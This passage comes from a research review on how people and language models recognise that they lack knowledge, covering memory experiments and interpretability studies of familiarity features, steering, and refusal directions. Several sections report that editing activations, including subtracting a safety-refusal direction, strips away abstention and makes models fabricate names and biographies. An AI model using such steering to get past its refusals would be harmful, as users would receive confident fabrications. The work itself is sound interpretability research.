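Gentner and Collins tested the inference experimentally. They couldn't easily control what participants knew, so they asked them to judge someone else's memory. Fourteen undergraduates read short scenarios and rated how likely a person was to have had a certain experience, from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly).

In one version of the bird scenario, the student rated how likely it was that someone who had seen an oriole and a starling had also seen a robin. In another, the student's niece knew a lot about birds and remembered seeing an oriole and a starling but not a robin, and the student rated how likely it was that she had seen a robin and forgotten it. Other versions made the niece a five-year-old who knew very little about birds, or replaced the robin with a wren, which the experimenters considered less memorable. The ten scenarios also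 included a burglary, with a television and a Timex watch in place of the robin and the wren, and the story of Cinderella, with the fairy godmother and the coachman.

On average, students rated the experience as fairly likely (1.26) when the scenario did not mention what the person remembered, and as somewhat unlikely (−0.78) when the person did not remember the experience. Ratings dropped much more for memorable items, as the first two rows of the table show.

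| Experiment and item | Average rating with no information about memory | Average rating when the person does not remember it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment, more memorable item | 2.39 | −0.97 |
| First experiment, less memorable item | 0.12 | −0.59 |
| Second experiment, more memorable item | 2.83 | 1.30 |
| Second experiment, less memorable item | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Second experiment, two related items remembered | 1.66 | 0.34 |
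| Second experiment, five related items remembered | 1.81 | 1.18 |

In the first experiment, students thought that a person was more likely to have seen a robin than a wren, but if the person remembered neither, the students rated the robin as less likely. The formula predicts this reversal if robins are harder to forget, because a claim that starts out more likely and ends up less likely must have had the higher h.

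The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence for the larger drop. Gentner and Collins found that the effect of forgetting depended reliably on memorability, but the difference between −0.97 and −0.59 was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, the memorable items again fell further than the others but still ended above them.

Ratings also depended on the expertise of the person in the scenario, averaging −1.46 after an expert failed to remember and −0.10 after a novice did. The effect was about the same size for memorable and less memorable items. The students apparently assumed that experts would remember more of everything in their field, including minor details.

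The result for the expert is stronger than it looks, because a niece who is fond of animals and knows a lot about birds is probably more likely than most people to have seen a robin, yet students gave her the lower rating. The result for the novice is harder to interpret, because a five-year-old has had less time to see robins, and students rated how likely she was to have seen one only after learning that she didn't remember it. Some of the fall from 1.26 to −0.10 could reflect her age rather than her memory.

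Most importantly, the students were rating other people's memories. The scenarios specified who was an expert and what that person had failed to recall, but someone reasoning about their own memory has to work out both.

### How people judge their own expertise

The second experiment tested whether people do this by noticing how many related facts come to mind while they search for a particular one. If you are trying to remember whether you saw a lynx at the zoo and can list many other animals you saw there, you might conclude that you remember the visit well and would have remembered a lynx.

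Another 14 students rated five scenarios in which a person remembered either two or five related items. In the zoo scenario, the person remembered a weasel and a zebra, or those two along with a gnu, a seal and a lion. Forgetting another item, such as the lynx, lowered the average rating by 1.32 points when the person remembered two items, but by only 0.63 when the person remembered five. If people judged expertise by counting remembered items, forgetting should have lowered the rating more when the person remembered five.

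Gentner and Collins offer two main explanations. The students may have known that recalling several items from a category makes it harder to recall another, in which case remembering five animals could explain why the person did not recall the lynx. Or the longer list may have led the students to think less about the person's memory and more about the visit. They may then have reasoned that someone who saw five kinds of animal probably saw others too.

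Their conclusion that the experiment ruled out the counting idea seems too strong. The scenarios did not describe anyone as an expert or a novice, and five remembered animals may not have suggested much expertise. Every student also rated the two-item versions before the five-item ones, so any change in how they used the scale over the session would look like an effect of the list's length. The man who was asked about the Mekong seems to have reasoned in the way the experiment failed to find. In Collins's analysis, he knew that the Amazon and the Nile were extremely long, and inferred that he would have known if the Mekong were too.

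The experiment makes it unlikely that people rely only on the number of facts they know. Gentner and Collins suggest that people may respond to how richly the facts in a domain connect with one another, or how much they overlap. A person who can only list zoo animals might feel less expert than one who remembers where each enclosure was and what happened there. Gentner and Collins did not test this, and they leave open how people judge their own expertise.

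### Rejecting what would have been memorable

Evidence about people's own memories comes from recognition tests, in which participants study some words or pictures and then pick them out from a longer set that includes new items, called distractors. Gentner and Collins describe one such experiment by Brown, Lewis and Monk (1977), in which people were more confident in rejecting distractors they judged memorable. A person who doesn't recognise a striking word on the test can reason that they would have remembered it if it had been on the list they studied.

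Brewer and Treyens (1981) found much the same in a real room. Their participants waited briefly in a professor's office and then tried to remember what was in it. They were most confident in rejecting the absent objects they rated as most noticeable. This confidence was justified, since they also recalled and recognised more of the noticeable objects that were present.

The same people made many mistakes about ordinary objects. Hockenbury's *False Memories of a Psychology Professor's Office* lists books, a filing cabinet, a telephone and a coffee cup among the things that participants falsely remembered. A professor's office usually contains books, so people remembered seeing them. These objects had a high false-retrieval rate and a low h, so people were unlikely to notice their absence.

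Familiarity with a place seems to help people reject photographs of it that they haven't seen before. Dobbins and Kroll (2005), in *Distinctiveness and the Recognition Mirror Effect*, showed people new photographs of places they knew well and places they didn't. People confidently rejected the photographs of well-known places more often, even though the places themselves were familiar. They seem to have reasoned that they would have remembered seeing a place they knew among the photographs. This fits what Gentner and Collins found for experts, but here people were judging their own memories.

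Strack and Bless (1994), in *Memory for Nonoccurrences*, describe a metacognitive strategy in which people confidently reject an item that they judge to be memorable but do not clearly remember. With less memorable items, people are less confident and turn to other cues, including the wording of the question. For example, "Did you see *the* hammer?" suggests that there was a hammer, unlike "Did you see *a* hammer?" People who think they could easily have forgotten a hammer may therefore say yes to the first question, which Strack and Bless call a presuppositional strategy. Their two studies supported both predictions.

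*Metacognition and memory for nonoccurrence* (Rotello, 1999), however, reports a series of experiments that found no evidence that people use an item's memorability to decide whether to reject it. Participants' judgments of how striking an item was did not predict whether they would reject it, and instructions designed to influence the strategy made no difference.

Ghetti (2003), in *Memory for nonoccurrences*, found that participants were better at rejecting distractors from the more memorable category than from the less memorable one. Ghetti also told some participants that others had forgotten a lot. Those participants accepted more of the less memorable distractors, presumably because forgetting now seemed a good explanation for not recalling an item, but they rejected the memorable ones as often as before.

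In a second experiment, Ghetti made items memorable by making them rare. Children and adults saw, for example, five drawings of animals among 35 drawings of objects. Nine-year-olds and adults were better at rejecting new animals than new objects, but five-year-olds were not.

After 35 objects, a new object may resemble something on the list, so people could instead accept it because it seems familiar rather than because they think they have forgotten it. But familiarity would not easily explain why a remark about other people's forgetting affected only one of the two categories. Together, the experiments suggest that people can use memorability to reject what didn't happen, though Rotello's results give reason to doubt that they do so in every recognition test.

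### Events that never happened

Pezdek, Finger and Hodge (1997) falsely told participants that, as children, they had once been lost in a shopping mall and had once received an enema. People more often accepted the story about the mall. Participants who rejected the enema story may have felt that they would remember an enema, or may have known so little about enemas that they inferred they had never had one.

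But an enema is less plausible than getting lost, it may be more memorable, and people are less willing to talk about it. Ghetti and Alexander (2004), in *If It Happened, I Would Remember It*, tried to separate plausibility from memorability by choosing eight events that varied independently in plausibility and salience (how much an event stands out). For example, an attack by a big black bird was implausible and salient, a trip to the Grand Canyon was plausible and salient, and a summer craft class was plausible but not salient.

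In their first study, 72 children and 24 undergraduates imagined that each event had happened to them and rated how well they would remember it, from 1 to 6. Participants of all ages thought they would remember the salient events better, rating them 4.55 on average, against 3.92 for the others. Adults also thought they would remember implausible events better than plausible ones (4.48 against 3.47), and nine-year-olds showed a smaller difference in the same direction.

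In their second study, they told new participants that some of these events had happened to them. The older children and adults were more likely than the youngest children to reject the false events and to use salience in doing so. Even five-year-olds had judged salient events to be more memorable, so the younger children's difficulty seems to lie in using that judgment. A child may know that a bird attack would be hard to forget, but not conclude that it never happened because they don't remember one.

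### When the strategy misleads

People are open to suggestion about events they think they could easily have forgotten. If they think this about getting lost in a mall, having no memory of it is only weak evidence that it didn't happen, and an interviewer's confident account can persuade them. This is reasonable up to a point, because a parent who says you once got lost is usually right, and you may well have forgotten. People go wrong when they trust someone who is making the story up, and some then develop a memory of the event.

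Other errors come from overestimating h. Ghetti and Alexander asked some undergraduates to imagine that the events had happened when they were eight, and others to imagine that they had been three. Few adults remember much from age three, and the researchers warned the second group that they might not expect to. Even so, the average rating was 3.60 for age three and 4.15 for age eight, a difference too small to be statistically significant with so few people. Someone who overestimates how much they would remember from early childhood could confidently deny something that happened.

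People may also pay too little attention to how they formed their memories. In part of Ghetti's second experiment, participants studied the pictures during a loud noise, and Ghetti told them that noise harms memory. Adults became worse at rejecting the less memorable items but were just as ready to reject the memorable ones. Strack and Bless's theory that people reject a memorable event whatever the circumstances predicts this result. Yet if the noise had been loud enough to stop participants from taking in the pictures, failing to remember even a striking one would not have been evidence that they hadn't seen it. A reasoner who considered only how memorable an event was would likewise deny the claim about last month's Olympic medal.

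### Two factors for a test of models

To test whether a language model makes this inference, researchers need to vary how memorable a fact would be and how much the model knows about the domain. They could vary memorability by asking whether a Canadian prime minister won an Olympic medal in office and whether one sprained a wrist in office. To vary domain knowledge, they could ask the medal question about prime ministers of a small island state that rarely appears in the training data.

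They should also match the claims for plausibility, as Ghetti and Alexander did. Models are easier to study than people in one respect, because researchers can measure a model's knowledge of Canada or the island state with a few hundred other questions about each, whereas Gentner and Collins had to describe an imaginary niece as an expert.

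## How models register that a name is unfamiliar

People often judge whether they know an answer by how familiar the question seems. Similarly, a language model's activations differ between names it has learned about and names it has not. This difference is called entity familiarity, where an entity is anything with a name, such as a person, a film or a city. It could supply the first step of a lack-of-knowledge inference, which is noticing that something is missing. But it is only useful if it affects what the model writes, so researchers change the activations and check whether the answer changes.

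### Sparse autoencoders and steering

As a model processes text, each of its layers updates a long list of numbers for every token. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers, the list has 2,304 numbers. These numbers are hard to interpret individually because each one usually helps represent many unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites this list as a sum of a few patterns, picked from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers penalise it during training for using many patterns at once, and the patterns it learns, called features, often correspond to something a person can name. If x is the list of activations, the autoencoder approximates it as

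x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed list of 2,304 numbers giving the direction of one feature, and each a is how active that feature is. For any token, nearly all the a's are zero.

Researchers use steering to test what a feature does. While the model is running, they add a multiple of the feature's direction d to the activations x, giving x + αd, and compare the output with what the model writes without the change. If adding the direction makes the model decline a question it would have answered, that direction can affect abstention, which a probe alone could not show.

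### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used both methods on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They took four types of name from Wikidata, a public database.

| Type | Number of names | Facts tested | A familiar name | An unfamiliar name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basketball players | 7,487 | Birthplace, birth date, teams | LeBron James | Wilson Brown |
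| Films | 10,895 | Director, screenwriter, release date, genre, duration, cast | *12 Angry Men* | *20 Angry Men* |
| Cities | 7,904 | Country, population, elevation, coordinates | San Francisco | Anthon |
| Songs | 8,448 | Artist, album, year, genre | "Yellow Submarine" | "Turquoise Submarine" |

The researchers first sorted names into known and unknown for each model. They gave the base model unfinished sentences, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", and checked its completions. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the rest.

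This sorting is sometimes wrong. A model can guess a song's genre without having learned anything about the song. It can also have learned about a player but fail on the particular facts tested, and Calderon and colleagues found that such failures are common.

Ferrando and colleagues then recorded which features were active on the last token of each name, when the model has first read the whole name. They scored each feature by how much more often it was active on unknown names than on known ones, or the reverse. For example, a feature active on 70% of unknown names and 10% of known ones would score 0.6. To find features that worked for names in general, they ranked each feature by its lowest score across the types of name. They also excluded any feature active on more than 2% of tokens in ordinary text.

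The best scores rose through the early layers of Gemma 2 2B, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. Features that worked for all four types were mostly in the middle layers, and the other two models showed the same pattern. One feature was active mainly on known names and another mainly on unknown ones. Misspelling a famous name as "Michael Joordan" was enough to activate the unknown-name feature.

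A later audit, *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026), tested the two Gemma 2 2B features on 800 names that had not been used to select them. The known-name feature had an AUROC of 0.874 and the unknown-name feature 0.745. Both are well above chance, but the unknown-name feature would still rank a known name above an unknown one about a quarter of the time.

Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation between the features and token predictability on ordinary web text, although the tokens that activated the unknown-name feature did tend to be less predictable. The comparison matters because the words of a famous title are easy to predict from one another, so a feature that only tracked surprising tokens would also separate famous names from obscure ones.

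Among 283 songs released after the models' training cutoffs, the unknown-name feature was active on 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama. The known-name feature was active on 6%, 22% and 13%, respectively.

This is the right result for a familiarity signal, but it also shows the signal's limit. A model can't use unfamiliarity alone to distinguish a made-up Beatles song such as "Turquoise Submarine", which it should say doesn't exist, from a song released last month, on which it should abstain.

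### Steering a chat model into refusing

Ferrando and colleagues found these features in base models, which have had no training in when to decline a question. They then tested the features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which its developers had trained to decline some questions it could not answer. They asked the model 100 questions about unknown names and counted how often it refused for lack of information.

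The model refused some of these questions without any steering. Adding the unknown-name direction at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the question made it refuse almost all of them, including one about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-name direction made refusals slightly less common. For example, the model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player, but it made up an answer with this steering.

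Altering the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-name direction sharply reduced refusals. This suggests that the model relies on something along that direction when it refuses.

Directions from the base model also worked in the chat model, which suggests that pretraining had already produced a distinction between familiar and unfamiliar names, and that post-training connected it to a new response, abstention. Developers may only have to teach a model what to do when a name is unfamiliar, because it can already detect that.

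The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-name direction did not reduce refusals at all. Stronger steering also does not always make a model more cautious. Gemma 2 2B gave Berlin as the birthplace of the player Leo Barnhorst when it was not steered. It generated a response that it had no access to such details at a strength of 200, and that it could find no information about him at 400, but at 500 it generated a description of him as a professional soccer player.

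Ferrando and colleagues also asked the model whether it was sure it knew a name. Without steering, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Steering moved its answers in the expected direction, but only slightly. These features therefore seem to affect the model's refusals more than its answers about its own knowledge.

### How unfamiliarity interferes with recall

The same features affect whether the model can retrieve a fact. To say which team Kawhi Leonard plays for, a model has to move information from his name to the place where the answer will begin. Components called attention heads do this by copying information from earlier tokens to later ones, giving each earlier token a weight.

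Ferrando and colleagues traced how models recall facts about a name by copying activations from a sentence about a known name into one about an unknown name and seeing which copies restored the right answer. Heads in the early layers gather the parts of the name at its last token. Later heads then extract facts from that token and carry them to the end of the sentence. In Gemma 2 2B, two of the important later heads (head 5 in layer 18 and head 3 in layer 20) promote words such as "Jamaican" and "reggae" when given the song "Boombastic".

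These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. When the researchers added the unknown-name direction, attention fell even for names the model knew, and adding the known-name direction raised it for names the model didn't know. As a control, they steered with ten randomly chosen features. The known-name feature raised attention significantly more than all ten random features in both Gemma models, and more than seven of the ten in Llama. The unknown-name feature lowered attention significantly more than nine of the random features in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but only one in Gemma 2 9B. The second-best unknown-name feature in Gemma 2 9B lowered it more than nine of them.

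An unfamiliar name can therefore make the model more likely to decline and less likely to retrieve any facts it has encoded about that name. If the unknown-name feature is active by mistake, as it might be for a misspelled name, the model could fail to recall those facts.

Ferrando and colleagues looked separately for features that predict mistakes. They compared a chat model's activations just before its right answers with those just before its wrong ones. The best feature in Gemma 2B, an earlier model, predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature is active on phrases like "remains under investigation" and on reports that someone's condition was not disclosed. It seems to represent information that is unavailable to anyone, and the model may have come to use it for gaps in its own knowledge as well.

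### "Can't answer" as the default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports a related mechanism in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million features and traced which features raised or lowered which others on a particular question. They then tested the resulting diagram by changing those features in the real model.

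One test used an invented person, Michael Batkin. When Haiku was continuing a text that began "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball", which is sensible because such a sentence nearly always ends with a sport. When Haiku was asked, in its role as an assistant, which sport Batkin played, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

Features related to sport pushed the model towards naming a sport in the second case too, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. This group's activation came mostly from the format of the conversation, so the group appears to be active by default whenever a user asks Haiku something. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened it. These also seem to be on by default when a name appears, since the parts of the name and a general feature for first names were enough to activate them.

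Michael Jordan's name instead activated features specific to him, which activated more general features for known entities and known answers. These general features inhibited the "can't answer" group, and Haiku answered "Basketball".

With this arrangement, a model declines unless something cancels the default, so it only has to detect that something is present. Detecting that a fact is missing would be difficult, because the network has no empty fields to inspect. Reiter's closed-world database also has a default response to a missing entry, but its default is "no", while Haiku's is closer to "I can't answer that".

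To test the explanation, Lindsey and colleagues boosted the known-answer features on the Batkin question, and Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited those features on the Jordan question, Haiku sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan. The researchers generally had to change features by much more than the features' normal activity to get interesting effects, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. They report that their method gave satisfying results on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from these prompts. The default circuit evidently operates on some questions, but these experiments can't show how many.

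The explanation accounts for one kind of hallucination. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers inhibited these features strongly enough, Haiku refused.

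Karpathy's name seems to have switched off the model's default of declining to answer, even though the model could not supply a paper he had written. The Israeli students who overrated their chances of recognising which state Yale is in made a similar mistake. The claim about a prime minister's medal contains no unfamiliar name, so this signal can't be how a model registers that it has no record of the medal.

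*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes using an autoencoder with 32,768 features to break down the direction that separates refusals from wrong answers in a much smaller model. A single feature, which promotes the opening word "As", carried the causal effect on refusals. The same search for a feature that marked wrong answers found only features for topic, phrasing and the format of an attempted answer. This fits the account of Haiku, in which the model needs no special signal to make up an answer and does so when nothing makes it decline.

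### Does the model normally use these features?

Ferrando and colleagues steered with changes about twice the overall size of the existing activations. Changes that large could trigger refusals through routes the model doesn't ordinarily use. Che and Li tested this in Gemma 2 2B.

They first repeated the original steering on 400 questions about unknown names, and abstention rose from 33% to 79%. The original scoring method, which searched for stock phrases, would have given 92% instead of 79%. The steering therefore did increase abstention, but by less than it had first appeared to.

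The researchers then measured the unknown-name feature's activation without steering on 400 new questions. Half the values were below 5 and the highest was about 32, whereas steering had pushed the activation to about 118. So they set the feature to chosen values, this time only at the last token of the name.

| Value of the unknown-name feature | Questions on which the model abstained |
| --- | --- |
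| Unchanged | 37.0% |
| 15.5, near the top of its normal range | 38.5% |
| 117.8, the value reached by steering | 49.0% |

The increase of 1.5 points is too small to distinguish from no effect. Only the extreme value clearly changed what the model did.

Another test paired 148 questions about unknown names with similar questions about known ones. The model abstained about 28 percentage points more often on the unknown names. If the unknown-name feature caused this difference, copying its value from each unknown-name question into the matching known-name question should make the model abstain about as often as it did on the unknown names. This copying reproduced 12% of the difference, and copying in the other direction removed 7% of it. For the known-name feature, the figures were 5% and 20%. All four estimates were too uncertain to rule out zero.

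A third test used things with two names, one common and one rare. For example, Gemma answered more accurately about a game when the question called it *Battlefield Play4Free* than when it used "BFP4F". Over 500 such pairs, using the common name improved accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying all the activations at the end of the common name into the question with the rare name improved accuracy by nearly as much (10.6 points), but copying only the known-name feature did not improve it.

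These results are evidence against the two features being the main mechanism, but unfamiliarity could still affect the answer. The activations at the end of a name clearly matter, since copying all of them restored the accuracy. Che and Li also calculated a broader direction, the average difference in activations between known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the normal position for unknown names along this direction into questions about known names reproduced 89% of the difference in abstention. Copying the position for known names into questions about unknown names removed only 7%. In Gemma, the figures were 27% and 61%.

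One explanation for the Llama result is that several parts of the model carry the same information. Adding a signal of unfamiliarity in one place would then be enough to cause abstention, but removing it from one place would leave the other copies intact. This redundancy might also explain why Ferrando and colleagues got such a large drop in refusals when they removed the unknown-name direction from the whole model. Che and Li found a similar contrast with a direction for refusing on instruction. Removing it everywhere lowered refusals by 45 points, compared with 5 points when they removed it at one token in one layer.

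Even a perfect signal of unfamiliarity may have little influence on the answer. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested the same Gemma chat model on 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. A probe separated the two sets perfectly from layer 5 onwards, but the model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

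Steering with the average difference between the two sets, which also separated them perfectly, made the model refuse *less* often. An autoencoder feature in layer 22 was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, yet making it up to 50 times stronger produced no additional refusals. The direction for refusing had a cosine of 0.12 with one of the two directions for detecting invented things and −0.06 with the other, where 1 means two directions are the same and 0 means they are perpendicular.

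The perfect separation probably overstates slightly how well the probe detects unfamiliarity, because "Norlandia" looks made up and a probe could learn to detect odd spelling. Galeone and colleagues respond that one attention head also separated obscure real things from common ones with an AUROC of 0.993, which spelling would not easily explain. Their samples were small, but the gap between what the probe could detect and what the model did is large.

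Editing activations along these directions gives considerable control over the model, whatever role the directions normally play. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), a study of Polish models, warns that steering can suppress abstention as easily as induce it.

### One direction for abstention, or several?

Models may also decline to answer because a question is ambiguous or a request is harmful. If all refusals depended on the same direction, adding it would make a model decline but wouldn't show whether the model had registered a gap in its knowledge.

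Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared three kinds of abstention, mainly in the open model Qwen3-4B. They wrote pairs of questions that differed only in the reason to abstain:

- **Ambiguity:** when the film *Casino Royale* came out, with or without "2006" to show which film.
- **Missing knowledge:** who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, which does not exist, or *Pride and Prejudice*.
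- **Safety:** how to pick the lock on a front door, or how to draft a weekly meal plan.

The abstention direction for each kind was the difference between the two sides' average activations over 64 pairs. In tests on another 128 pairs, adding a direction in the middle layers generally made the model abstain more and subtracting it made the model abstain less. Random directions had no clear effect.

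The three directions overlapped only a little. At the layers where steering worked best, the cosine was 0.19 between knowledge and safety (an angle of 79 degrees), 0.16 between ambiguity and knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and safety. The overlap is real, because the cosine between unrelated directions in this model would usually be within about 0.02 of zero.

This small overlap was enough for steering along one direction to affect the others. When asked who played Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*, Qwen first answered that it did not recall any such character. After Itai and colleagues subtracted the *safety* direction, it named Emily Lacey, a made-up actress. Changing the knowledge or safety direction affected all three kinds of abstention. Changing the ambiguity direction affected abstention due to missing knowledge but had almost no effect on abstention for safety.

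*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found much more overlap between refusals for missing knowledge and refusals for safety. The study covered three chat models and a specially trained version of each. At the layer where the directions for the two kinds of refusal agreed most, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79.

The two studies used different models, but their methods may explain more of the disagreement. Son and colleagues kept only questions that all six of their models refused and paired them with similar questions that all six answered, so both of their directions include whatever changes in a model when it is about to refuse. Itai and colleagues chose their pairs without checking how Qwen would respond, so their knowledge direction includes cases where it was about to make something up. Itai and colleagues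 also took their directions from slightly different layers, while Son and colleagues reported the layer with the closest match.

Son and colleagues also found that a probe trained to recognise safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80 to 86% accuracy. But a probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58 to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. They suggest that models first commit to refusing, through a mechanism common to both kinds of refusal, and that later layers specify the reason.

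This evidence suggests that the three kinds of abstention share a component but do not reduce to a single direction. The shared component makes it harder to infer a model's reasons from its refusals, because an intervention unrelated to knowledge can make the model say it doesn't know, or stop it from saying so.

### From "I don't know" to "there is no such thing"

All these experiments count a response as a refusal or abstention if it doesn't answer the question. Several therefore group abstentions, such as "I have no information about Wilson Brown", with denials, such as "there is no such player". In Haiku, the "can't answer" features are active both when the model says it has too little information and when it disputes the premise of a question.

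Che and Li repeated the steering experiment and sorted the answers into groups. The table shows how many of the 400 answers about unknown names fell into each group.

| Response | Without steering | With steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Says the answer is unknown or uncertain | 52 | 116 |
| Says the name or premise is invalid | 43 | 105 |
| Says it lacks the access or ability to answer | 29 | 79 |
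| Simply declines | 8 | 16 |
| All responses without an answer | 132 | 316 |

Turning up the unknown-name feature made Gemma less willing to answer, but apparently didn't affect whether it responded with "I don't know" or "that doesn't exist". Steering more than doubled the number of denials, but other non-answers increased about as much, so denials made up 33% of non-answers both before and after steering.

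In a lack-of-knowledge inference, that choice would depend on whether the model could be expected to recall the thing if it existed, but none of these experiments varied how well known the thing would have been.

Two examples from Itai and colleagues differ in this way. Asked who wrote the national anthem of Pineworth, Qwen replied that Pineworth was not a real nation. Asked about Susie Trenton, it reasoned that she wasn't one of the main characters it remembered, and gave no definite answer. These responses are appropriate because a model should have read about every country but could easily have missed a minor film character. But these are only two examples, which the researchers picked to illustrate something else, and Qwen could have learned to talk about countries and film characters differently without estimating what it ought to know. A fairer comparison would keep the name and change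 only what it refers to, by asking about a country called Pineworth and then a village called Pineworth.

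## Why a familiar name does not mean the fact is known

Many people know that Robert Lewandowski is a Polish footballer but could not list the titles he has won. Language models, too, have often learned some facts about a person but not others. Ferrando and colleagues found features that distinguish names a model has learned about from names it has not, but these features don't show whether the model has learned any particular fact about a familiar name.

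A lack-of-knowledge inference depends on the difference between recognizing a name and knowing the fact. A model that detected only that Canada's prime ministers are familiar would not detect that it has no record of the medal.

### Famous, obscure and invented Poles

In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) tested four models from the Polish Bielik family, with 1.5 to 11 billion weights. The questions covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each group had 42 famous names, 42 obscure but real ones and 42 invented ones that sound Polish. The prompt asked who or what the name was and told the model to answer in one sentence. Brzezinka recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

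A probe separated famous from invented names with AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00 in every model and every group. Invented names can look odd, so a better test compares famous athletes with obscure real ones. The probe's AUROC on that test was at least 0.998, but it fell to between 0.82 and 0.91 when the probe had to separate obscure athletes from invented ones. The signal therefore mostly reflects how familiar a name is to the model, and is a poorer guide to whether the name belongs to a real person.

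Brzezinka also tried a measure of how concentrated a layer's activity is in a few neurons, which needs no training on labelled examples. If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, that neuron's share of the activity is pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σaⱼ², and the measure is the sum of the squared shares, Σpᵢ². It equals 1 if only one neuron is active and 1/n if n neurons are equally active. For each model, Brzezinka picked the best layer and the better of this measure and a closely related one. This separated famous from invented athletes with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.98. Picking the best results inflates such scores, but the same search on shuffled labels rarely got above 0.72.

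A probe trained on one kind of name usually worked on the others, with a mean AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99 depending on the model. The largest drops involved cities, for which the question began "what is" instead of "who is". When Brzezinka asked "What do you know about…?" for both writers and cities, probes trained on writers scored at least 0.999 on cities. Probes trained on cities still did worse on writers, and their score fell to 0.82 in the largest model.

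The smallest model's activations separated famous from invented athletes about as well as the largest model's did, but its answers about the famous ones were much worse. The table shows how many of the 42 famous athletes each model described correctly in all five attempts.

| Parameters | Probe AUROC, famous or invented | Correct, strict grading | Correct, lenient grading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
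| 1.5 billion | 0.991 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 billion | 1.000 | 2 | 16 |
| 7 billion | 0.990 | 10 | 24 |
| 11 billion | 0.997 | 19 | 33 |

The strict counts are probably too low, because the grader could fail an answer just for stopping at the length limit. Lenient grading, which ignored cut-off sentences and harmless omissions, shows the same rise. When the small models made a mistake, they usually identified the athlete correctly and then invented an achievement, such as a world championship for Lewandowski.

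Brzezinka then looked for a signal that predicts which famous athletes a model would get right. In the eight comparisons with enough athletes in both groups, probes scored from 0.58 to 0.93, and three did no better than a probe trained on shuffled labels. The highest score came from the largest model, so that model may have a usable signal, but 42 athletes are too few to establish it.

The Bielik models almost never declined to answer. Of 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of which concerned obscure or invented people, two were refusals and one was a hedge. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but Google's Gemma 4 12B, given the same prompts, refused in all five attempts for 28 of the obscure athletes, 24 of the invented ones and 7 of the famous ones. The Bielik models' tendency to answer even when they lack the relevant knowledge therefore probably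 comes from their post-training.

Familiarity can also make a model answer about the wrong person. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, gave three commercial models short texts about ordinary people with celebrities' names. Some texts gave no hint of the person's job and mentioned only, for example, that they had joined a choir. The models were told to label the person's occupation from the text alone or choose "cannot determine". One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, gave the celebrity's occupation 17 percentage points more often than when the person had an invented name. Reminding it that the person might just share a famous name eliminated the error.

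### Degrees of familiarity

Famous and invented names are extremes, so near-perfect scores on them can hide differences between models. In a follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka tested twelve models on 240 invented names and 1,200 real Polish names spread evenly over ten levels of popularity on Wikipedia.

In the largest Bielik model, the correlation between the probe's familiarity score and a name's page views was 0.57. In Gemma 4 and Qwen3, which are not specialised in Polish, it was never above 0.11, even in models with 12 or 14 billion parameters. The amount of Polish text a model has learned from seems to affect this correlation more than the model's size does. Two general-purpose models had correlations of 0.10 and 0.19, while versions of them trained further on Polish text had correlations of 0.28 and 0.36.

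The largest Bielik model's accuracy also rose with popularity, from 6% for the least-viewed names to 68% for the most-viewed. Across this range, the familiarity score predicted, with an AUROC of 0.76, which names the model would usually get wrong. Models learn more about popular subjects, so familiarity is a fair guide to accuracy when the names range from obscure to famous. It helps much less with finding the missing facts about someone the model knows well, which fits the weak results for famous athletes.

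Checking whether five sampled answers agreed predicted errors slightly better, at 0.81. A model that makes up a detail will often make up a different one the next time, but detecting this requires several answers.

### Steering Gemma 4 into refusing

Only Gemma 4 12B refused often enough for Brzezinka to study what causes refusals. Brzezinka steered the model along the difference between its average activations for famous athletes and for obscure and invented ones, taken at layer 30 of 48. Steering towards unfamiliarity raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering towards familiarity cut refusals about the obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent made-up biographies instead. Random directions of the same size never produced a refusal, and at high strengths they turned the text into nonsense.

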